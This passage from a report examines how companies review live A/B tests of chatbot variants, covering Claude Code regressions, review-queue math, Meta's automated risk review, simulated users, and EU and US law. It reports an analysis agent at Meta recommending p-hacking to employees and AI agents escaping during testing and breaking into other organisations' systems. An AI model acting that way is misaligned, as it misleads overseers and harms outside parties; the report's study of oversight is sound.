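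The company should plan how to end the test before it begins. Telling users at the start that the personality is temporary and letting them save their conversations would both help, even if the warning slightly weakened the comparison. The company can withdraw a variant that is only too clingy over a couple of weeks, but it has to withdraw one that encourages suicide the same day and should have help ready for the people who will miss it.

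## Whether safety review can find the faults and keep up

Since a rollback can't undo some kinds of harm, it would be better to catch a bad variant before anyone uses it. To do that, reviewers have to recognise the fault and get to the variant while the company is still willing to wait. In spring 2026, Anthropic put three changes to Claude Code through its usual checks and released them all, but each made the product worse.

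### Three changes that passed the checks

On 23 April, Anthropic published its account of what went wrong. The three changes were the lower default reasoning effort, the instruction to keep answers short, and one meant to make it cheaper for people to resume old sessions.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it when choosing the next step. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to do this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn and keep only the latest block. The model then continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also made them reach their usage limits sooner.

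| Change | Dates in use | What the checks found first | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay on most tasks | Users' complaints |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing | Users' reports, then over a week spent finding the cause |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Nothing in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evaluations |

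The checks failed for different reasons. Anthropic's tests detected the loss in quality from lower effort, but the company decided the time saved was worth it. More testing wouldn't have helped, because the company had misjudged what users wanted.

The length limits got through because Anthropic had run too few evaluations. Even the right evaluation can miss a 3% drop if it is small. Suppose the new prompt cut a model's success rate on coding tasks from 70% to 67%. The number of tasks each version must attempt to have an 80% chance of detecting this is about:

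7.84 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,750

With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so a drop of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed to detect it, but a quick check of a few hundred tasks could still easily miss a fault of this size.

The bug in the code that clears old reasoning is the most worrying case for supporters of review. Several human and automated code reviews missed it, as did tests of the separate parts, tests of the whole product, and Anthropic's own staff using the software. It appeared only when someone returned to a session after leaving it for an hour, which testers rarely do.

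Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to investigate. One, on how the system queued messages, was running only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most sessions, so engineers couldn't reproduce what users reported. Running many tests at once can therefore make each variant harder to review, in addition to giving reviewers more variants to read.

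Supporters of quick testing can point out that users found what the reviewers had missed, and Anthropic thanked the people who sent in reports. But when Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, it couldn't at first tell them from the usual ones. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the product seemed erratic. A control group on the old settings would have made the pattern much easier to see.

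None of the three was a safety failure in the usual sense, and nobody had thought any of them was dangerous. But a rule that keeps answers short could cut a warning about a medicine as easily as an explanation of code.

Besides the broader evaluations and soak periods, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact version that the public gets. It also promised to keep testing what each line of the system prompt does by removing it, and to make prompt changes easier to audit. These controls are sensible, but the soak periods apply to changes that might make the model less intelligent. Anthropic had thought of clearing old reasoning as a way to save time and money, so someone would first have had to suspect that it could also affect the model's intelligence.

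Anthropic also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but it is one bug, and Anthropic already knew it was there.

### Why queues grow suddenly

Suppose that the maker of the warmer chatbot has reviewers who can properly examine 10 changes a week. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard formula for the average time from submission to decision is:

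average time in weeks = 1 ÷ (10 − changes arriving per week)

| Changes arriving per week | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 days | 1 |
| 8 | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| More than 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a week, going from 8 arrivals a week to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to their work but makes the average wait four times as long. Reviewers can't save unused time for busier days, so if nothing arrives on Monday and six changes arrive on Tuesday, a backlog forms. They can clear it only with spare capacity. At 9.5 arrivals a week, they have spare capacity for only half a review, so a backlog of five takes ten weeks on average to clear. At 12 arrivals a week, the backlog keeps growing and reaches about 100 changes after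 a year.

A manager who saw reviewers coping comfortably with 8 changes a week might reasonably expect them to cope with 10.

More predictable review times shorten the wait. If every review took exactly the same time, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals would fall from two weeks to about one. The company can also review urgent fixes first. If reviewers interrupt other work for each safety fix, and one arrives every two weeks, these fixes get a decision in less than a day on average, while everything else waits slightly longer.

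The formula also shows why a busy review team is under pressure to rush. If the reviewers spend 9% less time on each change, they can handle 11 a week instead of 10. With 9.5 changes arriving a week, the average turnaround falls from two weeks to under five days. Nothing else the reviewers could do would please the product teams as much, and nobody would notice the difference in quality for a while. An overloaded team may therefore keep meeting its deadlines while finding fewer and fewer faults.

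### More changes than people can read

Companies are producing code much faster than they used to. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. From July to September, daily code contributions per engineer averaged over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the rise for a typical engineer at 8 times in the second quarter. The average across engineers isn't quite the same measure as the figure for a typical engineer, but the growth between the two quarters is still striking.

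The figure per engineer matters most here because engineers also review the code. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read it all with the same care. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The number of safety reviews doesn't have to grow as fast as the amount of code. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a large set of changes. Much of the code probably has no effect on how a model treats its users. But even a small share can be more than a human team can review. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, or about 115 a week for one product.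 A team that could examine only 10 a week would need a way to choose them.

If the code is also getting better, each change needs less scrutiny. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says people at the company are writing better code with AI, and cites a fall of a third in code rollbacks (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). This is good news if the total number of rollbacks fell by a third. But if each change is a third less likely to be rolled back, a company making ten times as many changes would still have almost seven times as many rollbacks. Engineers also roll back only the changes whose faults they notice, so the count wouldn't include a change that slowly made people dependent on a chatbot without anyone noticing.

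In a later version of the filing, Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve faster than it could measure and evaluate them. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company gets the data late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. Outsiders know even less, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that existing data can't show whether people's ability to oversee AI development is keeping up. It proposes that companies track measures such as how their researchers spend their time.

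AI can also help with the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now checks every proposed code change before it goes in. When the company tested it on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a real gain, because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs. But about two-thirds would still have reached users, and Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms. Because the reviewer looks for defects in code, it may also miss a new personality that encourages dependence.

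### Automated risk review at Meta

Meta has gone furthest in automating the review of products as well as code. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, staff had to approve an update to Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook before it could go to billions of people. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review some projects, for instance if the risk is new, but the product team mostly decides whether to ask for a review.

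Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents showed it was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic. Harbath thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would have to use more AI, because people can do only so much in a given time, but that people would still need to check the systems.

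Meta disputed the report. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". In an interview covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Sherman said that people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and that software applies them. He said that anything the rules flag or don't cover goes to a person.

If that is how it works, it seems a good use of software, which can check things like deletion rules reliably. The weak point is the questionnaire. Suppose the team behind the warmer chatbot is asked whether its change creates new risks for teenagers. The team answers no in good faith because it thinks it has only adjusted the tone. The software then correctly applies the rules for a change in tone, and a new risk to teenagers could go unreviewed.

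Meta has since relied more on the system. In October 2025 it laid off more than 100 people from its risk team, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates, and people would audit them later. People would still review high or novel risks. An audit after launch can improve the rules for later reviews, but only after users have already used the variant.

Meta's chief compliance officer, Protti, reports in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that the company does tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts check it for accuracy, and Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti says the results are dramatically better but gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the system finds more faults or just processes more forms. Even a low error rate would matter,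 because if Meta automated 18,000 reviews a year and wrongly cleared 1 in 100, it would release 180 risky changes.

The strongest criticism of the plan comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI repeats the patterns in its training data, so an AI reviewer trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve and couldn't recognise a new kind of risk.

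The second half of this argument goes too far, since Opus 4.7 found a bug that several human reviewers had missed. The first half is more convincing, but it also applies to human reviewers. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite an internal Meta document that allowed the company's AI characters to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. A person or program that faithfully applied that standard would have cleared a harmful chatbot. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji therefore want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them, so that outsiders can challenge the standard too.

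### AI agents that analyse experiments

AI has also changed the evidence that reviewers get from a live experiment. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta's staff use to look up and question the results of A/B tests. The language model chooses which analyses to run and in what order, but people still decide what to launch. Ordinary code calculates every number in the tables and charts, so the model can't invent a result.

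The agent is good at finding mistakes in the data. When asked about an odd measurement, the agent worked out in ten minutes that the system was counting some events twice on days when the versions in the experiment rotated. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day.

But the agent was also too accommodating. In a number of sessions, it recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the data until one gives a statistically significant result. For example, it suggested removing the readings from days on which a variant had done badly. Some employees were asking for this. One asked whether there was any seven-day period in which a variant's result was significant, and another asked for valid reasons to leave out a date that was spoiling the result.

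Computing every number with reliable code doesn't prevent this, because the code correctly computes the answer to a badly chosen question. If someone tests a useless variant on ten unrelated measurements, separately for each of four weeks, at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false success is about 87%.

People p-hacked long before they had agents, but the time an analyst needed for each extra comparison used to limit it. Daley and colleagues observe that this limit is gone because another comparison now takes a few seconds. They don't report how many sessions went wrong.

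The same habit could hide harm. If complaints about the warmer chatbot rose sharply one Sunday, a team that wanted to launch it might ask the agent whether there was a good reason to exclude that Sunday. There might well be one, such as an outage, but a team that looks for reasons to exclude data only when the results are bad will end up with a guardrail metric that nearly always passes.

Meta now audits finished sessions for searches of this kind, and for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results. Under its rule, people may look anywhere for a fault, but should base a launch on the measurements and duration they chose beforehand. A safety reviewer can easily check whether a launch followed this rule if they get the original plan with the results, but not if they get only a polished summary.

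### Simulated users

If a language model could simulate users, a company could see how people might react to a variant before any real person used it. OpenAI's replayed conversations test only the chatbot's next answer, while a simulated user can also reply to that answer, express annoyance, or leave.

*AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Amazon's shopping site. The researchers created 1,000 simulated shoppers with invented ages, incomes and habits, and gave each a shopping task. Half saw the normal list of search filters and half saw a shorter one. At each step, software summarised the page, the model chose an action such as searching or buying, and a browser carried it out. The shoppers with the shorter list made 414 purchases, and the others made 403. Lu and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant and that a parallel test on two million real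 customers found a difference in the same direction.

The evidence is weaker than it seems. Each simulated session ended with one purchase or none, and for 414 and 403 purchases out of 500 sessions each, the usual test gives a chi-squared value of about 0.8, which is far from significant, whereas the paper reports 5.51. Its main table also shows real customers' behaviour only with the normal list, so readers can't check that the short list changed it in the same direction. The simulated shoppers took about 6 actions per session, compared with 16 for real customers, and searched 1.4 times instead of 6.4. Lu and colleagues don't offer the system as a replacement for testing on real users.

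The clearest account of when a simulation can work comes from Spotify. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, start from the fact that simulated people needn't behave exactly like real ones. A company can correct for the difference if it has data on both. Let μ(x, y) be the average real outcome among people with characteristics x for whom the model predicted y. Then:

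estimated effect = average μ under the new version − average μ under the old version

This gives the right answer if two conditions hold. The first, called surrogacy, is that the simulation captures every way the variant affects people. Once you know a person's characteristics and simulated outcome, also knowing which variant they had should not help you predict their real outcome. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between simulated and real outcomes is the same in the new test as in the company's old data.

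The simulation and the correction could both easily fail for the warmer chatbot. If the chatbot affects people mainly by keeping them company late at night, and the simulated users don't get lonely, the simulation will miss the main effect. And if the company learned its correction from tests of shorter answers, it has little reason to trust that correction for a new personality.

Persson and colleagues tested their method on old headlines from the website Upworthy, using 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Questions lowered the share of real readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, predicted a fall of 0.045 points, only 39% of the real effect. The two best correction methods raised that estimate to 0.079 and 0.072 points. Persson and colleagues say this closes the gap, because the remaining difference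 could be due to chance. But the corrected estimates still recover only 62–68% of the effect, even though Upworthy had thousands of past headline experiments to learn from.

A company can check surrogacy on its past changes, but passing that check doesn't guarantee that surrogacy holds for a new change. Long-term harm is harder to predict, because the simulation would have to predict how people behave this week, and that behaviour would have to predict whether they are dependent in a month. Persson and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot on real people, which should be larger when a wrong launch would do more damage or when the change is less like earlier ones. For a new personality, the simulation is mostly useful for finding things to look for in the pilot.

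Another approach is to let the AI decline to answer. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked a model to look at two versions of a web page and predict which had won a real A/B test. On 330 tests the model scored 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did better when it answered only if most of its repeated votes agreed. It then gave a verdict on about half of the tests, and scored 0.31 on those whose real result was statistically significant. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells such predictions, which makes these modest results more believable.

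Even that may not last. On tests the researchers had held back, and with a stricter rule requiring every vote to agree, the model gave 33 verdicts and scored −0.10. That is too few verdicts to settle the matter, but an earlier run had also given verdicts on 31 of those tests, and the two runs agreed on all 31. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so asking it the same question repeatedly is a poor way to check it.

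### Ways to keep up

To compare the remedies, suppose the chatbot's maker now produces 100 changes a week, a little below the rate for Codex, and 2 of them are harmful. A human review finds 80% of the faults in the changes it covers, and the existing team can do 10 reviews a week. An automated screen also catches 80% of harmful changes, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Remedy | Average time for a review | Harmful changes released per week |
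|---|---|---|
| Hire enough reviewers to handle 102 changes | Half a week | 0.4 |
| Allow only 8 changes a week | Half a week | 0.03 |
| Review a random 8 and release the rest | Half a week | 1.9 |
| Screen everything and have people review what it flags | 2 days | 0.7 |

Hiring would take ten times as many reviewers, and they would all need enough training to be worth having. It also doesn't help much to put several of them on the same change if they think alike. Dooskin gave 15 experts the web page test as well. They tended to agree with one another but did no better than chance. The number of independent opinions in a group of n people is roughly:

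n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between their judgements. At the experts' r of 0.53, 15 people are equivalent to about 1.8 independent opinions, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.9. Safety reviewers may agree less than experts judging web pages do. But if they have similar training and work from the same checklist, adding a psychiatrist or a teenager's parent would probably help more than adding a fifth engineer.

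A cap looks safest in the table mainly because it stops 92 changes a week, most of them harmless and some of them fixes. Teams would also combine ten edits into one large variant, which is harder to review than any of them alone. And a cap on changes to prompts, defaults and personalities would have missed the bug in Claude Code's handling of old reasoning, because the change that caused it was meant only to save computing power. A cap works best when it covers the kinds of change that most need a person's judgement and keeps them arriving more slowly than reviewers can handle, say at 80% of capacity.

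Random sampling provides an estimate of how many changes are harmful, but it protects hardly anyone directly because most harmful changes go out unread. In a year, the team would examine 416 changes and find six or seven harmful ones, enough to know that the rate is closer to 2% than 0.2%. The team would probably never find a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 changes.

Screening makes the best use of a small team, but the team's workload depends heavily on the false alarm rate. In the example, the screen flags 6.5 changes a week. If it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless changes instead of 5%, it would send the reviewers 11.4 a week, more than they can handle, and the queue would grow without limit. The company would then be tempted to make the screen less sensitive.

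The company could also let people appeal to a human reviewer, but appeals would correct only the mistakes that delay products. A product team will appeal if it thinks the screen has wrongly blocked its variant. When the screen makes the dangerous mistake of clearing a variant it should have blocked, the team has no reason to appeal, and the users who would have objected don't know about it. The company could therefore let any tester or safety researcher send a cleared variant to a human reviewer. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering model of April 2025 and might have done so.

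Reading a few cleared changes at random is a slow way to find out what the screen misses. In the example, only about 1 cleared change in 230 is harmful, so reviewers who read two a week would expect to find one every three years or so. The company would learn much more by giving the screen 50 old variants that turned out to be harmful, as Anthropic did with its old bugs, and counting how many it catches. That test covers only the kinds of harm the company already knows about, so someone still has to read some cleared changes without knowing what to look for.

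## What the law requires and who should enforce a limit

Few laws deal directly with changes to a model that people already use, so a company can cap its experiments, screen them or do neither. The main laws come from the European Union, California and New York. They are mostly meant to prevent disasters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so almost none of them apply to the warmer chatbot.

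### Europe's rules for tests on people

The EU has a law that combines prior review, consent and limits on a test. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* lets a company test a high-risk AI system on people in real conditions, but the company must:

1. write a plan that covers the test's methods, length, location and participants, and get a national authority to approve it;
2. register the test in an EU database;
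3. obtain participants' informed consent, and protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability;
4. put qualified people in charge, with the authority to do the job;
5. finish within six months, or within a year if it explains to the authority why it needs longer;
6. make sure that people can reverse and disregard what the system decides or recommends.

If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This stops a slow authority from blocking tests indefinitely, but an overloaded one will approve plans that nobody has read.

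Article 61, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires the company to tell participants, before they agree, about the test's aims, its expected length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. The police may skip consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not affect the participants negatively. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and reduce the danger at once, or suspend or end the test. The company is also liable for any damage under ordinary EU and national law, which gives third parties some protection even though nobody asks for their consent.

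None of this applies to the warmer chatbot. Article 60 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and, under recent amendments, AI in some regulated products, such as toys. A general chatbot is neither. Article 60 also covers only tests done before a system goes on the market, while an A/B test usually compares versions of a product already on the market.

If Article 60 did apply, the warmer chatbot might well fail the last condition, because a conversation that has encouraged a suicide cannot be reversed the way a rejected job application can be reopened.

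The testing rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but IT Brief UK notes that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act, including the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. A test that meets Article 60's conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market, so a company can run it without first meeting the main duties. Until those duties begin, this benefit is worth little, and the company unfortunately has a reason to launch a hiring tool without an approved test. Michelle Meyer has warned of the same problem with consent rules that cover experiments but not launches.

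### When a changed model needs a new assessment

The EU has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to follow them. Signing is voluntary. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported the code. CSET expects regulators to presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act, although the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

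The code has two levels of review. The lighter one consists of quick evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that each company chooses and justifies. A company could define these points by time, computing power, the number of people with access, or the tools the model can use. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that tests AI models, schedules the evaluations after each phase of further training and before the model gets new tools, among other points. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which commits to less, the company "may from time to time" run such evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model.

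The heavier level is a full assessment, in which the company identifies the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers that come from the most advanced capabilities. It analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company must do a full assessment before it first releases the model, and again whenever it has good reason to think its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. New tools, further training or a serious incident could be good reasons.

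If a company has to assess a model because it deliberately changed it, it must finish the assessment before the change reaches the market. Under the AI Act, supplying a model for free still counts as making it available on the market, and there is no minimum number of users, so an A/B test on 1% of European users seems to count. For changes significant enough to require an assessment, Europe has something close to the strict rule that no user gets a variant before it is reviewed.

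The code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, far longer than Cursor's five-hour cycle. The company may reuse any part of an old assessment that still applies, which should make most repeat reviews much shorter.

A warmer tone probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk under the code. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest, but it means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, and a chatbot that flatters lonely people isn't obviously doing that. The code also lists public mental health among the risks a company should consider. However, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also flatter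 people.

Even if regulators treated the warmer tone as manipulation, OpenAI's framework would provide little review before the test. In it, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to evaluations beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the code, which requires measurable risk levels for all four named risks. The framework is a public summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail in private.

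A company can also reduce its obligations by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not expect the risk to arise in a materially different way. The model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The company then doesn't need outside evaluators or six-monthly reports for that model.

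This makes sense for small updates, since repeating a month of biological weapons tests after every change in tone would waste scarce reviewers' time. But a model that has passed its own assessment can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, and the code lets companies ignore minor increases in capability. After many updates, a model could therefore be very different from the one outsiders last examined, as has happened with medical devices under a similar US rule. The benchmarks also measure capabilities, so they may not detect that a chatbot has become more flattering.

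### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report lists details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

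The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to describe in its own published framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, so the company that makes the change also classifies it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, gives no explicit test. Anthropic has proposed the same wording for a federal law, also without a definition.

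If the chatbot's maker does count the warmer tone as a substantial change, it would have to publish the report by the day of the release, but it wouldn't have to wait or get approval. The risk summary would probably leave out emotional dependence, because it only has to cover catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crimes committed without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Sixty suicides in separate homes wouldn't qualify, because they wouldn't be a single incident.

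The definition of "deploy" may contain another gap, because it excludes giving a model to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate it. Lawmakers presumably had outside testers in mind, but a company could argue that an A/B test is also meant to evaluate a variant. The argument seems strained, since the people in the test are ordinary customers using the product in the ordinary way. But if a court accepted it, the company could run the whole experiment before it had to publish anything.

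New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved a heavily amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended transparency report mirrors California's, and it has the same undefined trigger. Unlike California's law, New York's creates a state office with the power to write rules, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes. The office could presumably define that trigger by specifying what counts as a substantial modification. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, but it covers the company's owners and contacts, not changes to its models.

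Neither state's law covers a company that only builds on someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes this for New York. The maker of a companion app could rent a model and give it a much warmer personality without having to file a report.

Here is what different events would probably trigger for a chatbot that both the EU code and SB 53 cover:

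| Event | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes the system prompt warmer | Nothing, unless its own trigger points cover prompts | A report, if the company considers the change substantial |
| It retrains the model to be warmer | A lighter evaluation | The same |
| It lets the chatbot send emails without asking | A full assessment first, if this materially changes what the model can do | Perhaps a report by release day |
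| It learns that the model contributed to a user's suicide | An incident report within 10 days, and perhaps a new assessment | Usually nothing |

A different California law, SB 243, more directly addresses the harms that a warmer chatbot might cause. Since January 2026, operators of companion chatbots have needed a procedure to prevent the chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue. The duty is continuous, so a change in tone doesn't trigger a new check, but a company that breaks its procedure during an A/B test can't use the experiment as an excuse.

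### What regulators and courts are doing

Companies can also break the promises that these laws turn into duties. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied and described a statement in its safety report as clarifying ambiguous language in its own framework. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune. The dispute shows a weakness of making companies follow rules they write themselves, since vague rules are harder to break. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the yearly outside audits in an earlier California bill, and an auditor might have spotted the ambiguity before the release.

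The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first big case concerns AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems during internal testing, as happened to Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the Commission later sent each company two sets of questions and had the answers by 24 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and what the companies had changed since.

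On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this covers the escaped agents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. In MLex (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that the Act can't create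 "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent loose in the real world.

The Commission probably has the better case, because the exemption expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions and Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from development as well as use. But its position is awkward, because if the rules apply only once an agent has escaped, it is hard to see how they could have required a stronger barrier before the escape. The Commission would do better to argue that the duty to assess development risks applied all along. Bloomberg's sources hint at this argument by describing the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during research.

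The exemption hardly matters for A/B tests, because they run on products already on the market, but it does matter for agents in training, like the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reported in October 2026. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. It is using its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, which doesn't depend on how much computing power a model used or whether a change was substantial.

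The FTC could use that power against the warmer chatbot. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. People in a secret test can't easily avoid a variant they don't know about, so the FTC would mainly have to show a substantial injury and weigh it against the benefits. A company that promised to announce changes and then hid one could also be charged with deception. But the FTC usually acts after the event, and its investigation may end without a ruling on live experiments.

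The private lawsuits are either narrow or extremely broad. The families suing over deaths mostly want compensation and a safer product. By contrast, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. Their suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings about the dangers. Even if they win, an order about the most advanced models would not necessarily stop anyone from giving an older model a new personality.

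### Approval, withdrawal or liability

Economists have studied whether it works better to approve a risky product in advance, withdraw it if it proves harmful, or make its maker pay for the damage. Two of their models are directly relevant to live experiments.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that nobody knows beforehand how much an algorithm will harm people other than its developer. They also assume that the developer has limited liability, so it can't pay for every possible disaster. They find that neither requiring approval nor requiring tests is enough to get the best result for society. Combining mandatory tests with liability comes close to that result if testing is cheap.

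A simple example shows why the combination helps. Suppose a variant earns a company 10 points but has a 10% chance of doing 200 points of damage to other people. A test that costs 1 point reveals whether it will do that damage. The company can pay at most 15 points in damages.

| Rule | What the company does | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launches without a test | 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 |
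| Liability only | Launches without a test, because it expects 8.5 points that way and 8 with a test | −10 |
| Mandatory test only | Tests, then launches even a bad variant | −11 |
| Both | Tests, then drops a bad variant, which would lose it 5 points | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

In this example, liability is enough to make the company act on a bad test result, even though the company can pay for less than a tenth of the damage. Requiring approval from a regulator who sees the results would work equally well. In practice, approval can fall short, partly because the regulator rules only on what the company submits. The company still chooses how risky a variant to build, and without liability it has little reason to build a safer one when a riskier one would also pass.

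The example assumes that the test reveals the harm and that victims win in court, and both assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. Thumbs-up ratings won't reveal dependence. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company would expect to pay 7.5 points for a bad variant and would launch it for the 10-point profit. The suits over deaths show how hard it can be to connect a death to a product, let alone to one version of it. Companies could make this easier by recording which variant each user had, and a law could require them to.

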